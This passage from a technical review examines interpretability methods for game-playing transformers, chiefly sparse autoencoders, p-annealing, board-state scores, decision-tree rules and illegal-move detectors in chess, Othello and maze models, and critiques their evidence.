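Even the linear probes do poorly on forks and pins. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the network does not represent these properties linearly, and say that more experiments are needed to determine whether it represents them at all. A low dictionary score for pins may therefore reflect how the network represents them, if it does, rather than a flaw in the dictionary.

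The perfect score for check has a different weakness. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so a feature could detect check by reading the transcript without working out the position. Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, tested this on 30 features that the original work had found to be perfect check detectors. When they left the plus sign out of the transcript, the features almost never fired. The network still had some information about the check, because about 60 per cent of its predictions were legal moves, compared with nearly all of them when the plus sign was present. It could also predict the plus sign from the preceding moves about 97 per cent of the time.

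Kutasov and Steinberg describe the work as five days of hacking that may contain bugs, but the result shows a limit of the random baseline. A trained network can carry a character forward to the place where researchers read its activations, and a random network does this badly, so a large lead over a random network does not prove that the trained network computes a property from the board. The features do influence the predictions. When Kutasov and Steinberg set all 30 to 0.3 of their maximum strength, the network became much more likely to move the king, whether or not the king was in check.

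### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues used the scores to test a new way of training SAEs. Ideally, training would limit the number of active features, but this number changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot minimise it directly. p-annealing replaces the L1 penalty with

λ Σᵢ fᵢᵖ

and gradually lowers *p* during training. At *p* = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as *p* approaches 0 it approaches a count of active features.

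The method ends at *p* = 0.2. At that value, raising a feature's strength from 1 to 2 adds about 0.15 to the sum, compared with 1 under the L1 penalty, so strong features shrink less. A weak activation of 0.01 adds about 0.40, compared with 0.01 under L1, so the method pushes small, noisy activations to zero. It still does not stop a dictionary from merging facts. A merged feature that replaces two features at strength 1 adds 1.07 at *p* = 0.2, compared with 1.41 under L1, so merging reduces the sum even more.

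Karvonen and colleagues keep *p* at 1 for the first 10,000 steps to reach a good region, then lower it linearly. At a low *p* the penalty is no longer convex, and training that starts there can get stuck in a poor solution, as they saw in early experiments.

Lowering *p* also changes the size of the penalty, so the coefficient λ has to change with it. At each update, Karvonen and colleagues compute the penalty on the most recent batches of activations with the old and the new value of *p*:

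λ_new = λ_old × (Σ fᵖ with the old *p*) / (Σ fᵖ with the new *p*)

If the recent activations add up to 50 with the old value of *p* and 60 with the new one, λ falls by a sixth to keep the total penalty the same. When Karvonen and colleagues kept λ constant instead, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a fixed *p*.

The main alternative to p-annealing was the gated SAE, which applies the L1 penalty only to the numbers that decide which features are active, so the penalty does not directly shrink the strengths of active features. An extra loss term also trains the SAE to reconstruct the activations from those numbers, using a frozen copy of the decoder. Gated SAEs need about 50 per cent more computation per pass than standard ones. Since p-annealing changes only the penalty, it also works with the gated design, and the paper tests both designs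 with and without it.

Gated SAEs and p-annealing both clearly beat the standard SAE and reduced shrinkage by a similar amount. Karvonen and colleagues measured shrinkage with γ, the factor by which one would divide the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the true activations. A reconstruction that points in the right direction but has half the right length gives γ = 0.5. Values were about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. Standard SAEs trained with p-annealing had coverage comparable to that of gated SAEs, although the gated ones recovered more of the loss in chess. In the post, Karvonen says that SAEs trained with p-annealing usually did best on the board scores. The paper therefore gives good evidence that p-annealing is an alternative to gating that takes less compute, and weaker evidence that it finds better features.

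### What the board scores add to L0 and loss recovered

Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features performed equally well when compared by L0 and loss recovered. The larger dictionaries scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction, as expected from their greater capacity, so L0 and loss recovered can miss a real difference between dictionaries. The two older measures are still useful, because coverage and reconstruction were both highest for dictionaries that recovered a large share of the loss with few active features. The features of those dictionaries also made the most sense on manual inspection.

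Some of the gain from size may arise because coverage takes the best match among all features, which gives a larger dictionary more chances to match a property by luck. The random baseline's scores at each size could show how large this effect is, but the paper reports only the baseline's best score. Board reconstruction is less prone to this problem because its predictions are tested on separate games.

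Other studies also suggest that reconstruction measures can be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four recent types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. *SAEBench* (2025), which compares SAEs for language models, reports that gains on proxy measures do not reliably lead to better practical performance.

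It is less clear that the board scores are good for choosing between training methods. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, in which a small first group of features must reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. In *SAEBench* they are slightly worse than other types on proxy measures but much better at separating concepts. On the chess scores, however, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that standard, p-annealed, gated, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs had similar peaks, and that the Matryoshka ones fell behind when more than about 150 features were active. The paper partly attributes this to 150 active features being a lot for a network with only 512 dimensions. The chess scores would therefore have given no reason to choose Matryoshka SAEs for language models, where they did best at separating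 concepts.

Results depend heavily on the sparsity chosen for the comparison. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of dictionary for OthelloGPT, all at roughly 220 active features, and got reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. Some of that spread would probably disappear if each type used its own best setting.

The board scores also work on features that did not come from an SAE. Karvonen scored MLP neurons directly, and they did surprisingly well, especially in Othello, although dictionaries gave better reconstruction. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess models with wider MLP layers and scored the neurons after the sixth layer for coverage. The widest model, with 16 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, reached 0.53. A dictionary of 4,096 features for a model with the usual four neurons per dimension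 reached 0.45, with a similar total number of parameters. Ordinary neurons can therefore reach a coverage of about 0.5, but SAEs are still useful because few people can retrain a network just to make it easier to read.

### Choices that affect the scores

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. Researchers choose the properties, so a dictionary gets no credit for a concept they left out. The method needs a domain where a program can compute whether each property holds, and so far it covers only chess and Othello. It also does not test whether the features are useful, for example in explaining why a network made a particular move.

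The paper does not list among its limitations that its main scores come from layer 6 alone. Karvonen's post partly fills this gap with scores for every layer, which rise and fall in a similar pattern for SAEs, probes and MLP neurons. However, all of these SAEs used settings from one that did well at layer 6, and those settings did not suit every layer. The chess dictionary for layer 3 had fewer than 100 working features and scored very badly, although most of the SAEs had looked reasonable on the older measures.

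The choice of positions matters more. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues score the network only at the full stop after the move number, just before White moves. This makes sense because the board has no clear state halfway through a move, and if the scores mixed both players' turns, labels by colour would fit the network's "mine" and "yours" representation badly.

The score uses only positions where White is to move, so "mine" always means White's. A feature for "my knight is on f3" therefore gets the same score as one for "a white knight is on f3", although the two would behave differently on Black's turn. In one of the paper's examples, a feature that seemed to detect knights on either e2 or e7 turned out to make sense from the mover's point of view, as a detector of an enemy knight one square in front of the opponent's back row. That is a white knight on e2 on Black's turn and a black knight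 on e7 on White's turn. A score that uses only White's turns would not distinguish this feature from a detector of black knights on e7.

Many features also depend on the place in the transcript. Kutasov and Steinberg sorted the characters of 100 games into seven groups, such as full stops, spaces and the letters that name pieces. For almost half of the features in a dictionary of 4,096, nearly all strong activations fell into one group. A feature that activates mainly in the middle of a move may therefore contribute nothing to either score, however well it tracks the board there.

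## Fitting rules to features and testing for illegal moves

Coverage and board reconstruction start from a list of facts about the board, and a feature scores only if it helps detect one of them. Two 2026 studies use the rules of Othello differently. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, searches for a rule for each feature that predicts when it is active. Cao and colleagues use rules about moves instead of positions, and test whether OthelloGPT's activations change when a game contains an illegal move.

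### Finding a rule for each feature

In a master's thesis at UCLA, Zhang trained a small transcript model on 5.7 million random games of Othello on a 6×6 board. The model has 6 layers and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. For each position with *k* legal moves, Zhang took the model's *k* most probable moves, and 99.62 per cent of these were legal.

Each layer then got two dictionaries of 8,192 JumpReLU features: a transcoder for the MLP and an SAE for the residual stream after the layer. Zhang trained them end to end, which means placing the dictionary inside the frozen model and minimising

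(the model's error in predicting the next move) + λ × (number of active features).

This loss has no term for reconstructing the activations. Zhang chose it because dictionaries usually reduce a large language model's predictive performance, so an unclear feature might come from the model or from a poor dictionary. The Othello dictionaries kept the model's accuracy within 0.33 percentage points of the original, and Zhang concludes that any remaining unclear features reflect the model's own representations. This conclusion is too strong, because the loss rewards correct predictions and a dictionary might compute them differently from the layer it replaces.

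To describe the features, Zhang wrote a program that computes about 700 yes-or-no facts for each position. Some cover what is on each square, which discs the latest move flipped, the last six moves, and which squares earlier moves used. Others are more abstract, such as the directions of the flips, the stage of the game, the number of legal moves and the state of the corners. Zhang left out strategy because the model was trained only on random play.

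A decision tree uses these facts to predict whether a feature is active. It applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, and each result determines either the next test or the prediction. For every feature, Zhang collected equal numbers of positions where it was active and inactive, and fitted trees up to ten tests deep. Zhang kept the shallowest tree whose F1 reached 0.99 on validation data, or the best tree if none did.

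Unlike coverage, this method gives full credit to a feature that combines facts. For example, a tree that tests two squares in turn perfectly matches a feature that is active only when both are "mine". But the score doesn't measure whether the dictionary covers the board, so a dictionary in which every feature detected the same full corner would get a perfect score. Zhang did find duplicates, with 29 copies of one layer 2 feature that is active when the corners and three of the edges are full.

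The equal sampling probably makes the rules look better than they are. Suppose a rule holds whenever a feature is active, but also in 2 per cent of the positions where it is inactive. On 100 active and 100 inactive positions, the rule has a precision of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.99. If the feature is active in only 1 per cent of real positions, then among 10,000 positions the rule holds in 298, the feature is active in only 100 of those, and the F1 is 0.50. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found a similar problem when they tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions of neurons. Correlation normally distinguished correct descriptions from ones that were too general, but not when half of the sample came from the most active inputs.

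### How the scores change with depth

The table gives the share of features whose tree passes each threshold and the L0 of each dictionary. The thesis reports the shares above 0.99, and the shares above 0.90 are calculated from its counts.

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | Transcoder L0 | SAE, F1 > 0.99 | SAE, F1 > 0.90 | SAE L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 85% | 13.6 | 35.8% | 50% | 29.7 |
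| 1 | 16.7% | 76% | 10.3 | 28.2% | 61% | 45.4 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 68% | 16.8 | 20.7% | 64% | 37.4 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 49% | 19.2 | 15.4% | 64% | 24.0 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 58% | 29.9 | 10.2% | 59% | 22.9 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 71% | 227.9 | 6.8% | 43% | 256.1 |

Zhang stresses the fall from 58.1 to 1.8 per cent for transcoders and from 35.8 to 6.8 per cent for SAEs, but this pattern depends heavily on the threshold. With F1 above 0.90, the transcoder share falls until layer 3 and then rises again, and the SAE share is highest in the middle layers. A deep tree with a high F1 explains little, because a tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endpoints. Zhang says that most of the layer 5 trees that pass 0.90 are too complex for people to understand.

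The high scores in the early layers are less impressive than they look. Several of Zhang's examples from layers 0 to 3 are features that stay active until someone plays on a certain square, such as "the sequence does not contain position 16". In Othello this means the square is empty, and Huben's dictionaries also found empty squares much more easily than disc ownership. The thesis has no random-network baseline like the one Karvonen and colleagues used, so it is unclear how many of these features a dictionary would find in an untrained model.

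The percentages also leave out features that were too rarely active to analyse. In layer 0, 543 transcoder features were active at least once, but only 258 had enough examples to fit a tree, so the 150 with near-perfect rules are 28 per cent of the active features. Zhang needed 291 features to keep the model's accuracy at that layer, more than the 258 analysed, so some of the rare features matter. In layer 5, 800 features were enough to keep the accuracy, and only two of them had a rule with an F1 above 0.99.

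### Opaque features or missing facts

Fitting may fail to find a good rule for a feature because no simple rule describes its activity, or because the rule uses facts that are not on the list. Zhang tried to separate these cases with random forests, each combining the predictions of 100 trees. If a forest predicts a feature well and a single tree does not, the list contains the right facts but one tree cannot combine them well enough.

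Both methods exceeded an F1 of 0.90 for 70.9 per cent of transcoder features and 70.3 per cent of SAE features. Only the forest did so for a further 13.3 and 7.7 per cent, respectively. Neither did for 13.1 and 20.0 per cent. Zhang labels these last features "Feature Insufficient" and concludes that the main obstacle is the list of facts. But both methods would also fail on a feature with no simple rule, so their failure doesn't show that the list is the obstacle.

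The comparison also cannot explain the fall to 1.8 per cent, because it uses the 0.90 threshold and the fall appears at 0.99. It also fits poorly with the results by layer, where a single tree scores above 0.90 for about half of all SAE features, compared with at least 70 per cent in the forest comparison. Zhang calls the score in the forest comparison "generalization F1", so it may come from different data, but the thesis does not explain the difference.

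Research on the standard 8×8 OthelloGPT gives better evidence that facts are missing. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues listed 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's discs with an empty square at one end and the player's disc at the other. They found 610 MLP neurons that were each active almost exactly when some pattern made one particular square legal, with an F1 above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. Neurons in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0, matched 75.2 per cent of the patterns.

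Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted decision trees to neurons in the same model, and Zhang's method builds on theirs. Their four-level trees predicted how strongly a neuron was active. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The neurons that fitted rules best were in layers 5 and 6 (the last layer is 7), which is nearly the reverse of Zhang's trend.

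Zhang's list includes the number and distribution of legal moves, and lines through the latest move, but the thesis does not mention the lines that make each square legal. A tree would have to build these from single squares. To check one short line, it must test that the target square is empty, the next square is "theirs" and the one after is "mine". Checking four lines to the same square can take nine tests, and a fifth would exceed the limit of ten. A single fact such as "this square is legal along a diagonal" would make most of these tests unnecessary.

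The missing lines therefore probably explain some of the low scores in later layers, but probably not all of them. The 8×8 model has four times as many dimensions and neurons per layer, so its neurons may be less likely to combine several functions. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Maar also disproved his own theory of how the MLP layers compute which discs flip. He saw this as possible mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out clear rules.

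The layer 5 dictionaries for the 6×6 model are also hardly sparse, with about 228 transcoder features or 256 SAE features active at a time in a space of only 128 dimensions. Zhang reports that changing λ had almost no effect because of how the optimiser rescales gradients, so there is no sparser dictionary for comparison. Adding the lines to the list and refitting the trees would be an easy test of the missing-facts explanation, but would not fix the lack of sparsity.

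### Changing features in a single game

Zhang also changed features while the model was running, to see whether its predictions changed as the rules implied. Squares on the 6×6 board are numbered 0 to 35. In one game, a layer 0 transcoder feature showed that the latest move was on square 32. Zhang swapped its activation with that of the feature for square 18. The probability of the two moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7 to 0.2 per cent, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05 to 14.1 per cent.

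Editing the model's representation of the board in layer 4 had a weaker effect. Zhang zeroed nine transcoder features whose rules involved an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that is legal only without that disc rose from 0.02 to 7.37 per cent, whereas switching off an unrelated feature did not change it. But the probability of the two moves that require the disc fell only from 25.68 to 21.84 per cent, so the model still behaved mostly as if the disc were there. The same edit in layers 2 and 3 did almost nothing. Editing ten SAE features for a disc on square 20 had a similar partial effect.

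Zhang had more success with the features for unused squares. Setting one of these SAE features to zero in layer 2 cut the probability of a move on its square by more than 90 per cent at all 14 steps where the move was legal. In another experiment, removing a transcoder feature whose rule combined several facts improved the model's predictions, raising the total probability of legal moves from 75.1 to 91.4 per cent. Zhang takes this as a sign that a feature does not have to help at every step.

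All six experiments used the same 32-move game. Zhang presents them as case studies because each feature needs a suitable position and its own expected result. The experiments show that some features with clear rules affect predictions in the expected direction, but not how common such features are. They also give no information about features without rules, which have no expected result to test.

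### Detecting an illegal move

Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves in Othello into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square where it encloses no opposing discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. The 8×8 OthelloGPT seldom makes illegal moves. Of 1,000 games that Cao and colleagues generated by sampling from its predictions, 885 contained no illegal moves.

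They first trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5, counting from 0. For each example, they replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one. The probe that distinguished legal from illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94. A probe that also classified the type of violation was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and did worst on occupied squares.

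Cao and colleagues also report that the probe directions for the three classes of violation point partly away from each other, which they connect to the classes being mutually exclusive. But they subtracted the average of the four directions (legal moves and the three classes) from each one. The four therefore sum to zero, so some of them must point partly away from each other. This makes the result weak evidence about how the network arranges the classes.

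Their other detector does not learn from labelled illegal moves. It measures how far the activation vector **z** travels from one move to the next:

dₜ = ‖**z**ₜ − **z**ₜ₋₁‖

The usual distance varies during a game, so Cao and colleagues computed its mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at each move number over a set of legal games, and converted each step to

gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ)/σₜ.

The minus sign makes g positive when a step is shorter than usual. The score for move *t* compares the four steps from *t* onwards with the four before it:

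Sₜ = √2 × (mean of gₜ to gₜ₊₃ − mean of gₜ₋₄ to gₜ₋₁).

If the earlier steps have the usual length and the next four are each half a standard deviation shorter, the score is 0.71, just above the 0.618 threshold that best separated legal from illegal moves.

The detector therefore responds when the network's activations start to change less than usual between moves. Its AUROC is 0.68 for all illegal moves, 0.76 for moves that enclose nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Comparing two legal replacement moves gives an AUROC between 0.485 and 0.508, close to the chance level of 0.5, across the dictionaries in which Cao and colleagues also ran the detector, so the signal is real but much weaker than the probe's. Step length also beat both the size of the activation vector and the angle between successive steps in eight of the nine spaces Cao and colleagues tested.

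They do not test why the steps become shorter. The steps may shorten because a move that encloses nothing flips no discs, so the represented board changes less. In that case, the detector might confuse an illegal move with a legal one that flips a single disc. Comparing legal moves that flip one disc with those that flip many would show whether this happens.

The researchers also chose the illegal moves and substituted them into the tests, rather than using the model's own mistakes. A model that plays an illegal move may represent the board incorrectly, and the move could be legal on the board it represents. A detector that relies on the model's reaction would then have little to detect.

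The rarity of illegal moves also makes the detector harder to use in practice. At the 0.618 threshold, it catches about 66 per cent of illegal moves and wrongly flags about 32 per cent of legal ones. Violations occurred in 115 of the generated games, or roughly one first illegal move in every 500 moves, so about one alarm in 240 would be correct.

### Eight dictionaries at similar sparsity

The detector works better with some dictionaries. Cao and colleagues encoded each activation vector with 8,192 features and measured the steps between successive lists of feature activations. The best dictionary, a gated SAE, raised the AUROC from 0.68 to about 0.75. The score combines all the features into one distance, so the dictionary only provides a different set of coordinates, and no individual feature needs a meaning. The researchers picked the best of eight dictionary types on the same 500 games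 they used to report its score, so some of the gain may be luck.

Types of dictionary are difficult to compare because they differ in the number of active features (L0), which ranged from 32.5 to 1,808 with default settings. Cao and colleagues found the best setting for each of the eight types, using the average of coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained. These settings had a mean L0 of 219, so they chose the version of each type with an L0 closest to 219. The final dictionaries had between 184 and 260 active features.

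Karvonen and colleagues released five of the eight dictionaries, which are the standard, p-annealed, gated, gated with p-annealing, and TopK types. Cao and colleagues trained the other three. BatchTopK limits the number of active features over a batch instead of on each input, SpaDE activates features according to the distance between the input and stored prototypes, and a new variant of SpaDE uses the angle instead. Cao and colleagues rescaled the activations for their own three dictionaries but not for the released five, so the two groups differ in scaling as well as design.

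Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the best board reconstruction score was about twice the worst, so the number of active features alone is a poor guide to how well an SAE preserves the board. Coverage reached only about 0.5 across the settings Cao and colleagues tried. But they point out that the scoring code gives no credit for empty squares and still divides by all 192 facts, so a dictionary cannot score above 0.667.

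The same ceiling may apply to the coverage of 0.52 that Karvonen and colleagues reported for Othello. Cao and colleagues left their scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with that work. If the ceiling does apply, 0.52 corresponds to about 0.78 on a scale that ends at 1. The linear probe's coverage of 0.99 cannot have been divided in this way, so the gap between probes and single features may be much smaller than it appears from the published numbers.

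### What a matching rule can certify

If a rule matches a feature on new games, sampled at their natural frequencies, the feature is a reliable sign of some fact about the game and can be used as a detector on similar games. The match does not show that the network uses the feature, or that it uses the feature for what the rule describes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit for step length. They show only that it correlates with illegal moves, and they leave causal tests to future work.

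A rule can correctly describe when a neuron is active without showing what the neuron does. Singh and colleagues examined the four OthelloGPT neurons whose trees best predicted that the latest move had flipped the disc on G2. Two of them update the represented board so that G2 belongs to the opponent, as expected. The other two write different information related to G2, so the network uses the same signal for more than one purpose.

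Language-model research has the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring the result, and cites earlier findings that a feature's activating inputs may not predict its effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more basic failure, in which a dictionary contains the correct direction but its encoder never activates it when the true feature is present.

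Singh and colleagues ran a broader causal test than Zhang's. For each of the 60 squares on which a player can move, they chose two lines of discs that could make the move legal and zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one of them. They compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other line did. Outside the centre of the board, the edit cut the move's probability to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with the matching line and 0.76 per cent of positions with the other.

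The tenfold difference is good evidence that the rules describe something these neurons do. The rate is low even with the matching line, which suggests that other parts of the network also support the move, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The same design would suit Zhang's features, because each tree identifies positions where removing a feature should matter and similar positions where it should not.

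## What dictionaries found that probes had missed

A probe finds only properties that someone has already described, but it recovers far more of those than a dictionary does. Any advantage dictionaries have in games must therefore come from finding properties that probes miss.

### Three ways for a probe to miss something

The simplest reason a probe misses a feature is that nobody has thought of the right label. Li and colleagues labelled Othello discs by colour, so their linear probes missed that OthelloGPT records discs as "mine" and "yours". A researcher can guess a better label without a dictionary. Nanda and colleagues also guessed the label for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the probe's direction for one of those discs cut the average number of errors in predicting the altered board's legal moves from 1.69 to 0.49.

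A probe may also read a property correctly along a direction that works poorly for editing it. Suppose a layer stores feature A along (0.8, 0.6) and feature G along (1, 0). To read A regardless of G's strength, a probe must use a direction perpendicular to G's, which is (0, 1). A at strength *a* then always gives a reading of 0.6*a*. But adding (0, 1) to the activations raises A by 1.67 and lowers G by 1.33, so the edit may fail if later layers rely on G. A dictionary with separate features for A and G would avoid this. So would a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation without A from the average with A. If G is equally strong in both groups, the difference points along A's own direction.

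Finally, a probe may detect a property without showing how the network builds it from other facts. The LessWrong post *A Sudoku Solving Transformer Represents the Board* describes an 8-layer transformer trained on written solutions to Sudoku, in which every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Probes for which digit fills a cell had an average AUROC of 0.983, surprisingly imperfect for clues that the network had just read. Probes for whether a digit could still go in an empty cell were perfect, and their directions overlapped for cells in the same row, column or box. This overlap suggested probing for whether a given row, column or box already contains a given digit, and these probes were perfect for all 27 rows, columns and boxes. Subtracting the direction for digit 8 in row 2 also cut the network's probability of placing an 8 there from almost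 1 to almost 0. In this case, comparing probes was enough to find the facts that the network combines.

A feature that no probe has found may be an artefact of the dictionary. Training can merge two facts into one feature because this lowers the sparsity penalty, and a dictionary finds some structure even in a network with random weights. Retraining the dictionary from a different random start can reveal features that depend on initialisation, but it does not rule out merging, since the penalty stays the same. Stronger evidence comes from outside the dictionary, such as the network's own weights or an edit that changes the network's behaviour in a predicted way.

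### Connections in a maze

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case that a dictionary found something probes had missed. Its transformers solve mazes written as text, on grids of up to 7×7 cells. Each cell has its own token. The prompt lists the maze's connections (pairs of neighbouring cells with no wall between them) in random order. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connecting symbol, the other cell and a semicolon. The prompt then gives the start and the target, and the network writes the path cell by cell. The mazes contain no loops, so each has one solution. A 6×6 maze in which every cell is reachable has 35 connections, or 140 tokens.

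Spies and colleagues studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each with 6 layers, 512 dimensions and about 19 million parameters. They differ mainly in how they represent a token's position in the sequence. Stan learns a separate vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into the attention calculation. Stan solves 96.6 per cent of mazes and Terry 94.3 per cent.

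An overlapping team had already trained linear probes on such networks in an earlier study, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023). The probes detected the walls around each cell using only the activations at the token that marks the start of the path. In the best network, they classified over 90 per cent of the walls correctly, although the outer walls are easy to get right because they are always present.

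Spies and colleagues say that intervening on features found with probes proved difficult in the earlier work, but they give no success rates. The 2023 paper reports no edits along probe directions and calls its evidence that the representation affects behaviour "suggestive but incomplete". The difficulty that motivated the use of dictionaries is therefore poorly documented.

For each network, Spies and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the residual stream after the first layer. About 21 features were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction left the average token error unchanged, at 8.18 for Terry and 6.35 for Stan. This is a weak check for Terry, because replacing the activations with zeros raised its error only to 8.52, whereas it raised Stan's to 8.61.

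Spies and colleagues then looked for the features that represent each connection. Comparing the features of a maze with and without a connection worked only sometimes, because adding a connection can change the solution path and therefore the features that represent it. They instead trained a decision tree for each connection to predict, from the feature strengths at a semicolon, whether that connection had just been listed. They trained each tree on 10,000 examples, half of them with the connection.

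In Terry, one feature was enough to identify each connection almost perfectly. In Stan, the trees used two features, one specific to the connection and a generic one, number 1422, that appeared in the trees for all connections. The generic feature is weaker. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), its maximum strength is 1.5, compared with 12.0 for the specific feature. A second SAE trained on Stan learned the same two-part code.

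The dictionary's new finding was the two-part code in Stan. The maze connections were not a discovery, because the decision trees needed labels for them. They are also easy to read at a semicolon, because the two cells have just appeared in the text, whereas a network has to work out who owns an Othello disc from many moves.

The sparsity penalty does not seem to have produced this code. Merging the two features into one per connection would lower the penalty, and 2,048 features are more than enough for the 84 possible connections on a 7×7 grid. Separate features make sense if the generic part varies independently of the connection, which fits Spies and colleagues' suggestion that Stan does not fully separate a token's position from the connection it lists.

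### Checking the features against attention heads

Spies and colleagues also found evidence of the connections in the networks' attention heads. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from a semicolon to the tokens one and three places earlier, which are the two cells of the connection. If the grid were coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads would attend more to cells of one colour and another to cells of the other. Neighbouring cells have opposite colours, so the two heads together pick up both ends of any connection.

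What these heads write at a semicolon can be calculated from the network's weights. For each head and each of the two cells, one multiplies the cell's token vector by the head's output matrix and by the attention the head gives that cell, then adds up the results. In Stan, the resulting directions agreed closely with the dictionary's, but only after Spies and colleagues subtracted 0.6 times the generic feature's direction from each specific feature's direction. They chose 0.6 to maximise the agreement, so the match is partly fitted. However, they used the same number for every connection, which left little freedom to force a match, so the result is still good evidence that these directions are not artefacts of the dictionary.

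Spies and colleagues also ran a test that did not use the fitted number. At the semicolon of a listed connection, they replaced one head's output with its average over 500 examples without that connection, then measured how the features changed. Stan's connection features changed when the heads expected from the chessboard pattern were replaced. Terry's features also changed, but with no clear division of work between the heads, so its attention pattern is harder to interpret than Stan's, although its features are simpler.

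### Switching connections on and off

To add a connection, Spies and colleagues raised its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the list has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each connection and counted an edit as successful if the network behaved as if it were in the altered maze. In one example, raising Terry's feature 250 opened a passage between (1,2) and (1,3), and the network changed its path accordingly.

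Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding succeeded in 35 per cent of cases and removing never did. A removal test needs a prompt with an extra connection, because a maze without loops has no other route once a connection on the path is gone. Stan fails on these prompts because they contain more connections than it saw in training, and it has not learned to use the later positions. When the extra connection was added through the dictionary instead, Stan could sometimes solve mazes that it could not have handled as text.

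Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence. Another possibility is that later layers can still read a removed connection from the two cell tokens, whose activations do not change when the feature is set to zero at the semicolons. Adding a feature does not face this problem, because nothing in the prompt marks the connection as closed. Editing the activations at the cell tokens as well would test this second explanation.

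When Spies and colleagues set the added feature to a fixed strength of 10 instead of its observed maximum, the edits were mostly less effective. A low success rate can therefore result from a badly chosen strength as well as from a wrong feature.

### Would a probe have failed?

Spies and colleagues argue that the two-part code explains why editing with probes failed on networks with learned positions. Editing along a single probe direction would also change the generic semicolon feature, much as the probe for A also lowers G in the two-dimensional example. This is plausible, but they report no probe edits on Stan or Terry. They also report that Terry stores each connection along a single direction, so editing with a probe should work there. Edits along probe directions also worked very well in OthelloGPT.

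The study lacks a simple test of probe-based editing. One would train a probe for each connection at the same semicolons, edit along its direction at several strengths, and compare the success rate with Stan's 35 per cent. The comparison should also include an edit based on the difference between average activations, which needs the same labels as the decision trees and no dictionary. Without these results, the study supports a hidden two-part code in one of two networks, but its claim that probes could not have been used for editing is only an inference.

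### Stable discs in Othello

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* claims more broadly that SAEs reveal more distinct and disentangled features in OthelloGPT than linear probes do. The paper uses maps of the board to compare the two methods at each layer of an 8-layer copy of the network trained for the study.

The SAE maps use ten dictionaries with different random initializations. They show how often each square appears among each dictionary's 50 best features with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of some square. The probe maps show, for each square, the number of MLP neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction for "mine". The SAE maps have clear patterns, with corners and edges prominent in layer 1 and central squares in layers 2 and 4. The probe maps are more dispersed, which, according to the paper, suggests that probes separate features less well.

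The comparison cannot support this conclusion, because one map describes features and the other describes neurons. The pattern on the SAE map shows which squares the dictionaries detect more often. A clear pattern is not obviously a strength, since a dictionary that detected every square equally well would produce a flat map. Huben's dictionaries also did best on ownership at the corners, where discs never flip. The threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since a feature that merges two squares can pass it for each of them. The pattern recurs across ten random starts, but all ten dictionaries share the same training objective and could share its biases.

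The paper's second experiment looks for a property that earlier work had not examined. A disc is stable if nobody can flip it for the rest of the game. The paper labels 104,000 positions by a rule that counts an occupied square as stable in three cases:

- It is a corner.
- It is on an edge and next to a stable square.
- It is in the interior and all eight of its neighbours are stable.

As described, this rule is wrong because it ignores disc colour. Suppose Black holds the corner A1, White holds B1 and C1 is empty. The rule counts B1 as stable because it is next to a corner disc, but Black can capture it by playing on C1. The rule also depends only on which squares are occupied, which the network can get directly from the list of moves. A feature could therefore match the label without representing anything about which discs can flip.

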